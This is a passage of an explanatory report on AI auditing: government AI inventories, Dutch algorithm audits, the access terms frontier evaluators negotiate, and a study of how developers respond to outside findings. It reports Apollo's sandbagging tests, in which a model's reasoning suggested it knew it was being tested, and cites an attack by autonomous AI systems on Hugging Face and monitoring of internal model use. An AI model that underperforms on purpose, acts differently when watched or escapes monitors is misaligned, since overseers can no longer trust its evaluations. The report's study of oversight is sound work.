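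Rapid growth like this is realistic. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 11 agencies reported 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. If New York's use is growing at a similar rate, the city could report a record number of AI tools every year without reporting a larger share of them. A record total would be better evidence of fuller reporting if an auditor picked some software contracts at random and checked how many of the AI tools in them appeared in the city's report.

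The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) covers 433 AI systems that 70 government organisations said they were using or had used. Only 5 per cent, or about 22, appeared in the government's public Algorithm Register. The organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half the systems against the benefits. For 35 per cent of the systems in use, they could not say whether the system was meeting expectations.

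About two-thirds of the systems mainly helped with internal work, such as turning speech into text, and many were experiments, so the low share is less alarming than it looks. But the Court also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, since the EU's AI Act puts extra conditions on high-risk ones. An inventory that depends on agencies' own classifications could therefore be long and still omit the systems that most need checking, or understate their risks.

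### What US agencies did with 35 recommendations

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the inventories of AI uses that federal agencies must publish. Twenty agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five had given complete information on each one. The inventories of the other 15 had gaps or errors, and two included software that the agencies later decided wasn't AI. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies and then recorded what each agency did. Its status notes, which run to August 2024, give these results:

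| What GAO asked agencies to do | Recommendations | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Correct their inventory of AI uses | 15 | 0 |
| Plan how to bring each AI application into line with a presidential order, or retire it | 10 | 0 |
| Review their legal powers over AI and submit a plan | 4 | 1 |
| Issue government-wide guidance, lists or staffing plans | 6 | 3 |

Agencies satisfied four recommendations, each by producing a document. The Office of Personnel Management satisfied two by publishing a memorandum about programmes that move staff between agencies. The Department of Transportation satisfied another by reviewing its powers and submitting its plans.

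The fourth recommendation counted as a success was that the White House budget office publish a roadmap for its AI policy. The budget office disagreed, saying that a new executive order already listed actions and deadlines. GAO accepted the order as full implementation. But President Biden had issued it in October 2023, before GAO's report came out, so it's unclear whether GAO's work led to the order. As GAO later noted, President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, after about 15 months.

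GAO didn't accept every document it received. It found that gaps remained in the Department of Homeland Security's 2023 inventory, so it kept that recommendation open. It did the same for the Department of Transportation, whose inventory followed the previous year's instructions. Many agencies had promised to finish by the end of 2024 or early 2025, so the figures probably understate what they eventually did.

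A more recent case suggests that the problem with inventories persists. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Small Business Administration failed to publish the required inventories from 2021 through 2024. Its first, published in March 2026, listed seven uses that officials described as far from full implementation. But according to ExecutiveGov, a senator asked in 2024 why the agency wasn't reporting AI that its officials had publicly said they used to detect fraud. The agency may have stopped using that software, or the new inventory may be incomplete. GAO recommended clearer policies, roles and documentation, and the agency agreed. Even with those changes, the agency could still leave fraud-detection software out of its inventory unless someone compares the inventory with the software its staff use.

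### Why Dutch agencies withdrew their algorithms

Dutch agencies stopped using several systems after outsiders had examined them. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that six of the nine algorithms failed checks on matters such as bias, data protection and access control. The auditors had looked for algorithms with a large impact and a high risk of misuse, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole government (Netherlands Court of Audit, *An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch government*, 2022).

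The minister responsible for digital policy promised immediate action, but the Court called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". One of the six was the police's Crime Anticipation System, which divided neighbourhoods into squares of 125 metres and predicted where and when crime was likely. The police hadn't checked it for bias, and they kept using it for another three and a half years, until December 2025. The Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* attributes the decision to stop to one of the police's regular evaluations and doesn't mention the Court. The audit may have influenced that evaluation, but the delay makes it hard to give the auditors much credit.

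Journalists got a much faster result. In August 2023, the investigative website Follow the Money reported on a police algorithm that predicted who would become violent. People it selected could face more frequent arrests and body searches. The police stopped using it within days (DutchNews, *Police to stop using algorithm to predict violent behaviour*, 2023). They had planned to re-evaluate the tool, which dated from 2014, but told the journalists they now doubted it was useful enough to justify doing so (NL Times, 2023). Follow the Money's article seems to have determined when the police dropped the tool, and their doubts probably made the decision easier.

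In 2020, a court ended a third system, which the government had used to look for welfare fraud, ruling that it broke European privacy rules.

Agencies also withdraw AI systems for reasons other than scrutiny. The organisations in the Court's 2024 survey had ended 141 AI systems, and said that 58 per cent of those had worked as well as expected or better. They ended some because they lacked the capacity to develop them further. The number of withdrawn systems is therefore poor evidence that audits work, since it includes many that nobody had complained about.

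### The probation algorithm with the wrong formulas

The clearest case of an official examination changing a system involves OxRec, an algorithm that Dutch probation officers used to estimate whether someone would reoffend. They used it about 44,000 times a year when advising judges and prosecutors. The Inspectorate of Justice and Security's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* found three faults in the software and concluded that OxRec hadn't made correct predictions since the probation service adopted it in 2018.

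One fault was that the software swapped the formulas for prisoners and people who weren't in prison. Another was that, for people with drug problems, it used the number 0.512 instead of the published formula's 0.571. In a typical statistical model of this kind, that error would lower a 40 per cent risk by one or two percentage points. The inspectors ran simulations and estimated that correct software would have put about 21 per cent of people in a different risk category for general reoffending, usually a higher one. If that rate holds for every use, over 9,000 cases a year were affected.

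Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, argued that the inspectors had overstated the effect. In NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), Fazel blamed the local software and said a simulation of 100,000 people showed an average difference of about 1 per cent. Both estimates could be right. If a category starts at 40 per cent, a one-point increase would move someone from 39.5 into it. Larger errors could also have cancelled out in the average, because the swapped formulas raised some people's scores and lowered others'.

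OxRec's formulas were public, and the inspectors described the probation service as transparent about using them. The fault was in the software rather than the documents, so someone had to compare the two to find it. In 2020, the professor Gijs van Dijck had publicly warned of a different problem, that OxRec might lead to ethnic profiling. The service decided there was no discrimination and took no steps to measure it. The inspectors later found that two of the inputs, income and a score for the person's neighbourhood, could discriminate against people with a migration background.

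The inspectors told the service's board about their first findings in July 2025, and the service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn. The service stopped using OxRec on February 12, 2026, when the government sent the report to parliament. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the report's cover letter, says the service paused the algorithm because of the inspectors' conclusions. This is unusually direct evidence of what caused a change. The service planned to bring OxRec back after fixing the remaining problems.

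Nobody knows whether the change reduced harm. The ministry says it can't reconstruct whether the wrong scores changed probation officers' advice, let alone judges' sentences. During the pause, officers rely on a structured questionnaire and checks by colleagues. An internal podcast had told them that their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin. If that was true, their advice could get worse until the algorithm returns.

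An agency can also have a good reason to keep using a criticised algorithm. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (December 5, 2026) reported that the Dutch benefits office still used an algorithm that the Court of Audit had criticised in May 2025, and still hadn't put it in the public register. The algorithm finds parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that staff can offer help early. By June 2024, over 1,800 parents had accepted help, and the algorithm had found most of them. The Court worried that fraud investigators could read the notes from staff's conversations with parents. The office could presumably block the investigators' access without ending the help, and it could register the algorithm either way.

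### Why a count of recommendations can favour paperwork

Audit offices and agencies often summarise an audit follow-up by how many recommendations the agency has carried out. Suppose auditors make ten recommendations to a child welfare agency. Nine ask for policies, training plans and reports, and one asks it to switch off software that wrongly flags families for investigation. The agency would score 90 per cent if it wrote the nine documents and left the software running, but only 10 per cent if it just switched off the software, which would do more for the families.

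Auditors have practical reasons to ask for documents. They can read a new policy and mark the recommendation as done, but they would need access, technical staff and perhaps months of data to find out whether a model had become less biased. If auditors are judged by how many of their recommendations agencies carry out, they also have a reason to ask for things that agencies will readily do. Even GAO's ten recommendations about retiring unsuitable AI asked for a plan, so an agency could satisfy one without retiring anything.

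The count can also miss real improvements. The US Environmental Protection Agency told GAO that it had put a new AI governance plan into effect, but it didn't supply the documents, so the recommendation stayed open. The OxRec inspectors made five numbered recommendations, about governance, regular validation, checking the software, following the law and reporting progress. They put their advice to repair the faults quickly or pause the algorithm outside that list, so a tally of the five would miss the pause, which was the one change that affected every new case.

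New York's result is even harder to interpret, because "partially implemented" could mean that the city had only written a single definition or that it had done everything except set up a complaints line.

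## Who pays AI evaluators, what they may see and what they may publish

Public auditors such as the GAO can examine an agency even if it objects. An outside evaluator of a frontier model usually needs the developer's permission, and the two sides negotiate what the evaluator may see, whom it may talk to and what it may publish. These terms limit what the evaluation can change, because engineers can't repair a fault that the evaluator had no chance to find, and customers and legislators can't press for a repair if they never hear about the fault.

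### From the finished model to the company behind it

The shallowest access is to a finished model, which the evaluator questions much as a customer would. Even here, the result depends on what the developer supplies. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which the model had a limited budget of tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still improving at the larger budget. A developer that paid for only the smaller budget would get a more reassuring result, even if everyone reported it accurately.

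With deeper access, an evaluator can study how the model produces its answers. Apollo Research tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it had reason to think that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly. Apollo could also read its reasoning traces, the notes it writes while working on a problem. In 52 per cent of these tests, the traces showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected it was being tested for alignment, that is, whether it behaves as its developers intend. In comparison tests without the incentive, the figure was zero. Apollo couldn't have detected this suspicion from the answers alone, and it means the good behaviour might not carry over to situations where the model thinks nobody is checking.

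OpenAI also gave the UK institute versions of models with some guardrails removed, unreleased prototypes of safeguards, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It switched off selected protections as well. This helps because a model with several layers of protection may refuse a dangerous request at the first layer, so the tester never learns whether the others work.

Some questions are about the company rather than the model, such as whether its monitors cover all staff use of the model and what happens when they raise an alarm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses as its main example an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose long before there was a finished model to test, so a check just before release would have come too late. Apollo had an interest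 in this conclusion because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator, one who works inside a company with access similar to its staff's, though the timing argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has done some work of this third kind. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw reasoning traces, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR has also reviewed companies' own risk reports. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of one report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer can find a weak argument this way, but still has to trust the company's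 answers.

### How much an auditor can conclude

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit.

| Level | What the auditor examines | How much the auditor takes on trust | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, for a limited time | Much of what the company supplies | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
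| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less of what the company says | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Company systems, processes and risks more fully | Less again | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | The same, with continuous checks | Not even that the company is honest, because the auditor can rule out major deception | Not yet |

Suppose a developer claims it monitors every internal use of its models. At AAL-1, an auditor might plant some bad behaviour and find that the monitor catches 90 per cent of it. That result is weak evidence for the claim unless the developer runs the same monitor everywhere. At AAL-2, the auditor could interview staff and compare the claim with internal records, but would still rely on the developer to provide complete records. An AAL-3 auditor would check more of those records independently. Only an AAL-4 auditor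 could say with confidence that the developer wasn't hiding a large group of unmonitored models.

The levels describe confidence in an audit's conclusion, not the company's safety, so an AAL-4 audit could establish with little doubt that a company was dangerous, and a company with only an AAL-1 audit might be very careful. A high level would also go out of date if the company changed its systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want audit reports to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change.

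AAL-1 is the recommended starting point for frontier AI in general. It is already the best current practice, so adopting it would mostly bring other developers up to the standard of the most open ones. AAL-2 would be a bigger change because the auditor would examine the company as well as its product.

### Evaluators who don't charge

Developers still do most of the testing themselves. A 2026 mapping of 75 system cards found that 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations in them were internal. That count gives a quick test the same weight as a month's work, so it doesn't measure how much scrutiny each model received. The mapping also found that funding for the remaining evaluations was concentrated. When a few funders support most outside evaluators, much of the outside testing could end if one of them withdrew.

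METR, one of the best-known evaluators, doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens. It has other funding, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. OpenAI does compensate some assessors, with money or cheaper computing. According to a summary of its policy by the marketing company Stan Ventures, the payment never depends on whether the result is favourable.

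In Gujarat, plants could no longer choose or pay their auditors. An AI evaluator that refuses a fee ends only the payment, because the developer can still choose not to invite it back. Suppose a developer renews each engagement with probability q. The evaluator can then expect 1/(1 − q) engagements, including the first. That is ten if polite reports keep q at 90 per cent, but only two and a half if blunt reports lower it to 60 per cent. An evaluator that exists to examine frontier models may care about that loss even if donors would still pay its salaries.

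METR can test some models without an invitation because anyone can download them. It lists several evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen that had no company involvement. But downloading a model doesn't give evaluators the company's training records or let them interview its staff.

Personal ties can matter too. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that many METR staff couldn't audit Anthropic under the rules accountants follow, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

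The point about authority seems right, because METR can't fine a company or delay a launch. The point about independence is harder to settle. People who understand frontier models well have often worked alongside the people who build them, so a strict independence rule could exclude many of the best evaluators. METR has also published conclusions that Anthropic, its host, can't have wanted, such as its disagreement in November about whether some models might already have crossed a warning threshold. One such disagreement doesn't prove that METR is always frank, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the ties decide its findings.

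### What the companies promised in September

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI made larger promises. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how models were trained. Amodei compared this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. He committed Anthropic to doing it whatever its rivals did. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

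That month, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four commitments was to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The commitments were voluntary and had no dates.

Constantin (2026) reported on September 22, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI had published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. The Gender Shades auditors gave companies similar notice. But the public still needs to know what the assessor found before the fix, or a later report could make the original testing look better than it was.

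On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

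Both sides could be partly right. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share information they shouldn't, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against people who have annoyed it. An outsider can't decide between the accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules said.

### Anthropic lets METR in

Anthropic had started to keep its promise by October 15, when *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access. Sizov's Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

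Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic designs its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

On November 5, METR published two reports that drew on extensive access to Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Under the terms METR described in both, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is a broader right than Anthropic had announced. The reports may have come under a separate agreement, so they don't show that Anthropic broke its word. They also don't show how the narrower terms Anthropic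 announced work in practice.

Anthropic used the broader right heavily. METR could freely share its main conclusions about how far AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but must trust METR's judgement of it. METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

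### OpenAI's narrower pilots

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research lab. Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside AI models.

Apollo will look for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control, and check whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR can choose its own priorities within that run, sample saved copies of the model, and read the monitoring records. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

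Goodfire's role looks the least like an audit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares it to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work could still make models safer. An evaluator whose findings go straight to the engineers may get more faults fixed than one who writes for the public, though its results will be harder for outsiders to check.

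The published terms for Apollo and Transluce can be compared with those Anthropic announced for METR:

| Engagement | Size or length | What the developer can keep out of a report | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | Whether it thinks each redaction was justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, and some of what employees say | How the gaps limit its conclusions |
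| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

The rule on internal-only models seems especially harmful. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it can publish results only on released models. If Transluce finds that the internal model deceives users, the public won't learn this from its report. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the research team will at least see them. The committee could act on a serious finding, but the public would have no way to know whether it had.

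Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and decides any request for more access. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee.

Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that the four assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of them seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covered some of the most sensitive tools and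 models that the company's researchers use.

These descriptions are compatible, because a team can have deep access to one training run and none to the rest of the company. That access may be enough to establish whether a model misbehaved during the run, but not whether managers ignored a warning about it. Altman's September promise covered much more. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible partners, but thinks the pilots fall short of that promise. He also points out that OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House accord without mentioning that promise.

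### When an employee tells an evaluator something

Von Arx argues that interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed. For example, an evaluator with a thousand log files may not know which one to open until an engineer mentions that something went wrong on a particular weekend.

OpenAI has approved some employees in advance to talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it ("attestation" in the agreement) or Apollo can establish it independently.

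Suppose an engineer says a monitor was switched off for two days. Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest to this, and can publish it if OpenAI agrees. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for a gap in the monitoring records and publish that instead. If it can't find one, it can say that OpenAI declined a request for attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said.

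The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can be wrong and a casual remark in a public report could mislead readers. A reporter would also want a second source, but wouldn't usually need it to be the company. The better the records, the less harm the rule does, so it does the most harm when the engineer's complaint is that nobody kept any.

The rule on approaching evaluators may matter more than the rule on publishing. An employee with a concern about their manager might not want OpenAI to know they are talking to an evaluator, and after the October dismissals some may be more cautious even about permitted conversations. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the approved list. It would be useful to know how often they ask and how often OpenAI agrees. Transluce has promised to report this kind of information about its own requests for access.

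### How much secrecy is justified

A developer's secrets can also be stolen from an evaluator that holds them. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information either time, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. These incidents might reasonably make a developer hesitate to send METR a copy of an unreleased model.

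However, the risk of theft is a better argument for careful access than for little access. METR's team at Anthropic uses Anthropic's laptops, and Transluce will work on OpenAI's devices in OpenAI's offices, so the most sensitive material needn't leave the building. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled conditions.

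Publication is different, because a developer can't take back a secret once its rivals have read it. Revealing trade secrets could also make AI less safe. If a report explained exactly how one company had sped up its research, others might copy the method, which would speed up the race that worried the evaluator. Anthropic gave a reason of this kind for its November redactions. But the same redaction could also spare a company embarrassment. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it could still remove confidential evidence for that finding.

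*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the strongest case for publishing more. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues that the science of keeping AI under control is too young for evaluators to issue simple verdicts. Companies' safety claims are often too vague to prove or disprove, and experts disagree about what the evidence means. If an evaluator publishes the evidence, other companies can copy methods that work, and scientists with no stake in the company can challenge the interpretation. Readers can also judge how thorough the evaluator was, so a company would gain less from a friendly but superficial review.

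Cotra accepts that this argument has a drawback. Evaluators have limited time and must respect some trade secrets, and even the Hugging Face report didn't include the investigators' prompts or code. But other scientists can do little with a verdict like METR's in November, which had most of its evidence removed. Such a verdict is still better than none, particularly when METR says how much is missing.

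As a compromise, a second evaluator could read the evidence that was redacted, under the same confidentiality rules, and publish whether it agrees with the first. The public still would not see the evidence, but would no longer have to rely on one organisation's judgement. Brundage and colleagues make the related suggestion that companies publish a redacted report and give the full one to their boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators.

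### Publishing the terms

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an evaluator's right to explain its conditions and limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement. Transluce will describe its own conditions using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard on minimum operating conditions.

If evaluators all followed a shared standard and disclosed who paid for the work, who picked the staff and what the developer removed, readers could more easily see which developers kept the most control. Developers might then compete to offer better terms, or at least avoid offering the worst.

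But AEF-1 hasn't kept restrictive terms out of Transluce's pilot. Transluce can follow the standard in documenting its conditions and still be unable to publish anything about the internal-only model. An evaluator that reports on its own independence may also overlook things an outsider would find important, such as the friendships Gyges describes. Brundage and colleagues want rules that constrain the relationship between auditor and developer. These include standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers.

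The White House accord now has dates but still few details. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. By the same day, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

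A company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, and the pledges set no date for finishing the audit. Anthropic and OpenAI already have agreements with outside evaluators, so they may need to do little more to meet the deadline, depending on who counts as an auditor.

METR's work at Anthropic has produced published findings, while OpenAI's new pilots have barely begun. Transluce's six-week pilot starts in early December, and Apollo's team has four months. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow with a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. OpenAI signed four agreements in response to a promise of employee-like access, but none of them clearly provides it. If OpenAI expands access as it says it will, the narrow pilots will look like a cautious start; otherwise, it will still not have clearly kept the promise.

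## What frontier developers do after an outsider reports a problem

Better access lets an evaluator find more, but the developer still decides what to do about the findings. Single cases are a poor guide to what usually happens next, because the best known are often ones that a company chose to publicise. For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors instead collected hundreds of evaluations and looked for public responses to the findings. The Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School published the results on November 18.

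### Following 179 serious findings

The researchers started with 449 reports on frontier AI that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings. A finding could be favourable, such as a model correctly refusing dangerous requests in a test.

The researchers then picked out 211 adverse findings. Each had to rest on evidence, concern a model or developer that readers could identify, and describe something that might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. The last condition makes the findings harder for a company to dismiss, because the industry had already expressed concern about such hazards in writing. It also narrows the study, presumably excluding findings such as a model giving men better career advice than women.

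The researchers set criteria for significant risk beforehand, and 179 of the 211 met them. The order matters because someone who already knew which findings companies had ignored could be tempted to call those significant.

| Stage | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct findings | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 | 19% |
| Adverse findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | 85% |
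| Significant findings without a documented company response | 154 | 86% |

A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific change, such as retraining the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and was in proportion to the problem. The company also had to describe the change publicly and explicitly credit the finding.

This is a strict test. Say a university group reports that a model gives dangerous help with hacking. The company passes if it writes that it retrained the model because of the group's result. It fails if it retrains the model and says nothing, thanks the group without naming a change, or announces "stronger cyber safeguards" without mentioning the group. Judging proportion also takes some discretion, so another team might have sorted some cases differently, but it would have had to reclassify 65 of the 154 to bring the share below half.

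### What the 86 per cent can mean

A company that fixed a fault privately, a company that fixed it without crediting anyone and a company that did nothing all end up among the 154. The other 25 findings, or 14 per cent, are the documented share. The share that companies really fixed is unknown. If every documented response worked, the two are related like this:

documented share = share fixed × share of fixes that the company documented and credited

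| Share of fixes that companies documented and credited | Share of problems they fixed |
|---|---|
| All | 14% |
| Half | 28% |
| One in four | 56% |
| One in seven | 98% |

Nobody outside the companies knows which row is closest to the truth, but there are good reasons to doubt the first. A company may be reluctant to credit an outsider because it doesn't want to help attackers or admit that its own staff missed something. Sometimes no single outsider deserves the credit, because the engineers had already found the fault or had heard about it from several people. If three groups report the same weakness and the company credits only the first, the count records the other two reports as unanswered. Similarly, most of the German health insurers that improved their websites had never replied to the researchers.

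Timing also makes companies look less responsive than they are. The latest reports in the collection came out in August 2026, so a company may have had only a few weeks or months to make a change and write about it. It may have retired an older model instead of fixing it. If a developer has let people download a model, it can't fix the copies they already have.

The 14 per cent could also be too high. The formula assumes that each announced change solved the problem, but the re-test of IBM's face software showed that a company's word isn't enough to establish that. If someone re-tested all 25 cases and ten of the repairs failed, only 15 of the 179 problems, or 8 per cent, would have a confirmed fix. Whether the other 154 were fixed would still be unknown, so the true share of problems fixed could lie anywhere from 8 to 94 per cent. A company might also credit an evaluator for a change it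 had already planned, which would make the evaluation look more influential than it was.

Some findings stay unpublished because an exit clause in the evaluator's contract lets the developer withhold them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that such a clause can encourage developers to take part, but can leave the public with only a statement that a review took place. Such clauses aren't universal. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval, although readers can't tell where each omission of supporting context occurs.

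With these findings missing, the public record makes companies look worse than they are if they mostly fix what they learn in private, and better than they are if they mostly bury what they don't intend to fix. Companies seem more likely to fix a weak safeguard that testers find shortly before launch, when engineers are already working on the model, and more likely to bury a finding that they shouldn't launch at all.

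The study concludes that there is limited public evidence of developers consistently responding in a way that outsiders can trace to the finding and verify. It doesn't show, or claim to show, that companies ignore 86 per cent of serious warnings. This narrower conclusion still matters to a hospital choosing a model or a legislator considering whether voluntary testing is enough, because in most cases neither could find out whether the developer had dealt with a known hazard.

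### One binding action

The Belfer Center team also looked for signs that policymakers had taken up the findings. It found them for 40 of the 211, and only one case involved binding action.

Many evaluations are meant partly to inform policy. The UK's AISI describes its mission in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. A test can serve that purpose even if the developer changes nothing, as long as someone in government uses the result. About four in five of the adverse findings had no documented use of this kind.

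The count of one government response is probably more accurate than the count of 25 company responses, because a company can patch a model without telling anyone, while a government can't easily impose a public rule in secret. More government responses may still come, since legislation often takes years and some of the findings were only months old. But for most of this period, a developer that left a reported fault alone had little reason to expect a government to order it to act, much like the Gujarat plants that were only slightly over the legal limit.

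According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, third-party assessments may confirm a company's safety claims or build confidence in them, add methodological independence and supplement the company's expertise. These are worthwhile purposes, but a company that orders a test to confirm a claim may plan how to publish a good result without preparing for a bad one, for instance by setting aside an engineer's time to work on the problem.

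### Fixes credited to government testers

Some responses would pass the study's strict test. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each credited US and UK government testers with finding weaknesses that the companies then fixed. These fixes are changes to systems, the third step of the ladder, and the companies themselves attributed them to outside testing.

The circumstances favoured a good response, because the testers could report a weakness privately and engineers could repair it without giving up the product. A company also wants good relations with governments that may regulate it or buy from it, so it could well respond quickly to an official tester but not reply to a student who embarrassed it online.

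These accounts also omit how many faults the testers reported. A company that describes six repairs may have been told of six faults or sixty. It also can't safely publish enough detail for readers to repeat the test. The government testers can repeat it, though, and they could say publicly whether a repair had held without explaining how the original weakness worked.

In 2026, OpenAI also widened its monitoring of training after an outside test had found gaps.

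### Reviews that changed a report

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show a different kind of response. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe, and METR publishes its opinion of the argument. The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), assessed the claim that two Claude models posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning harmful action that a model takes on its own.

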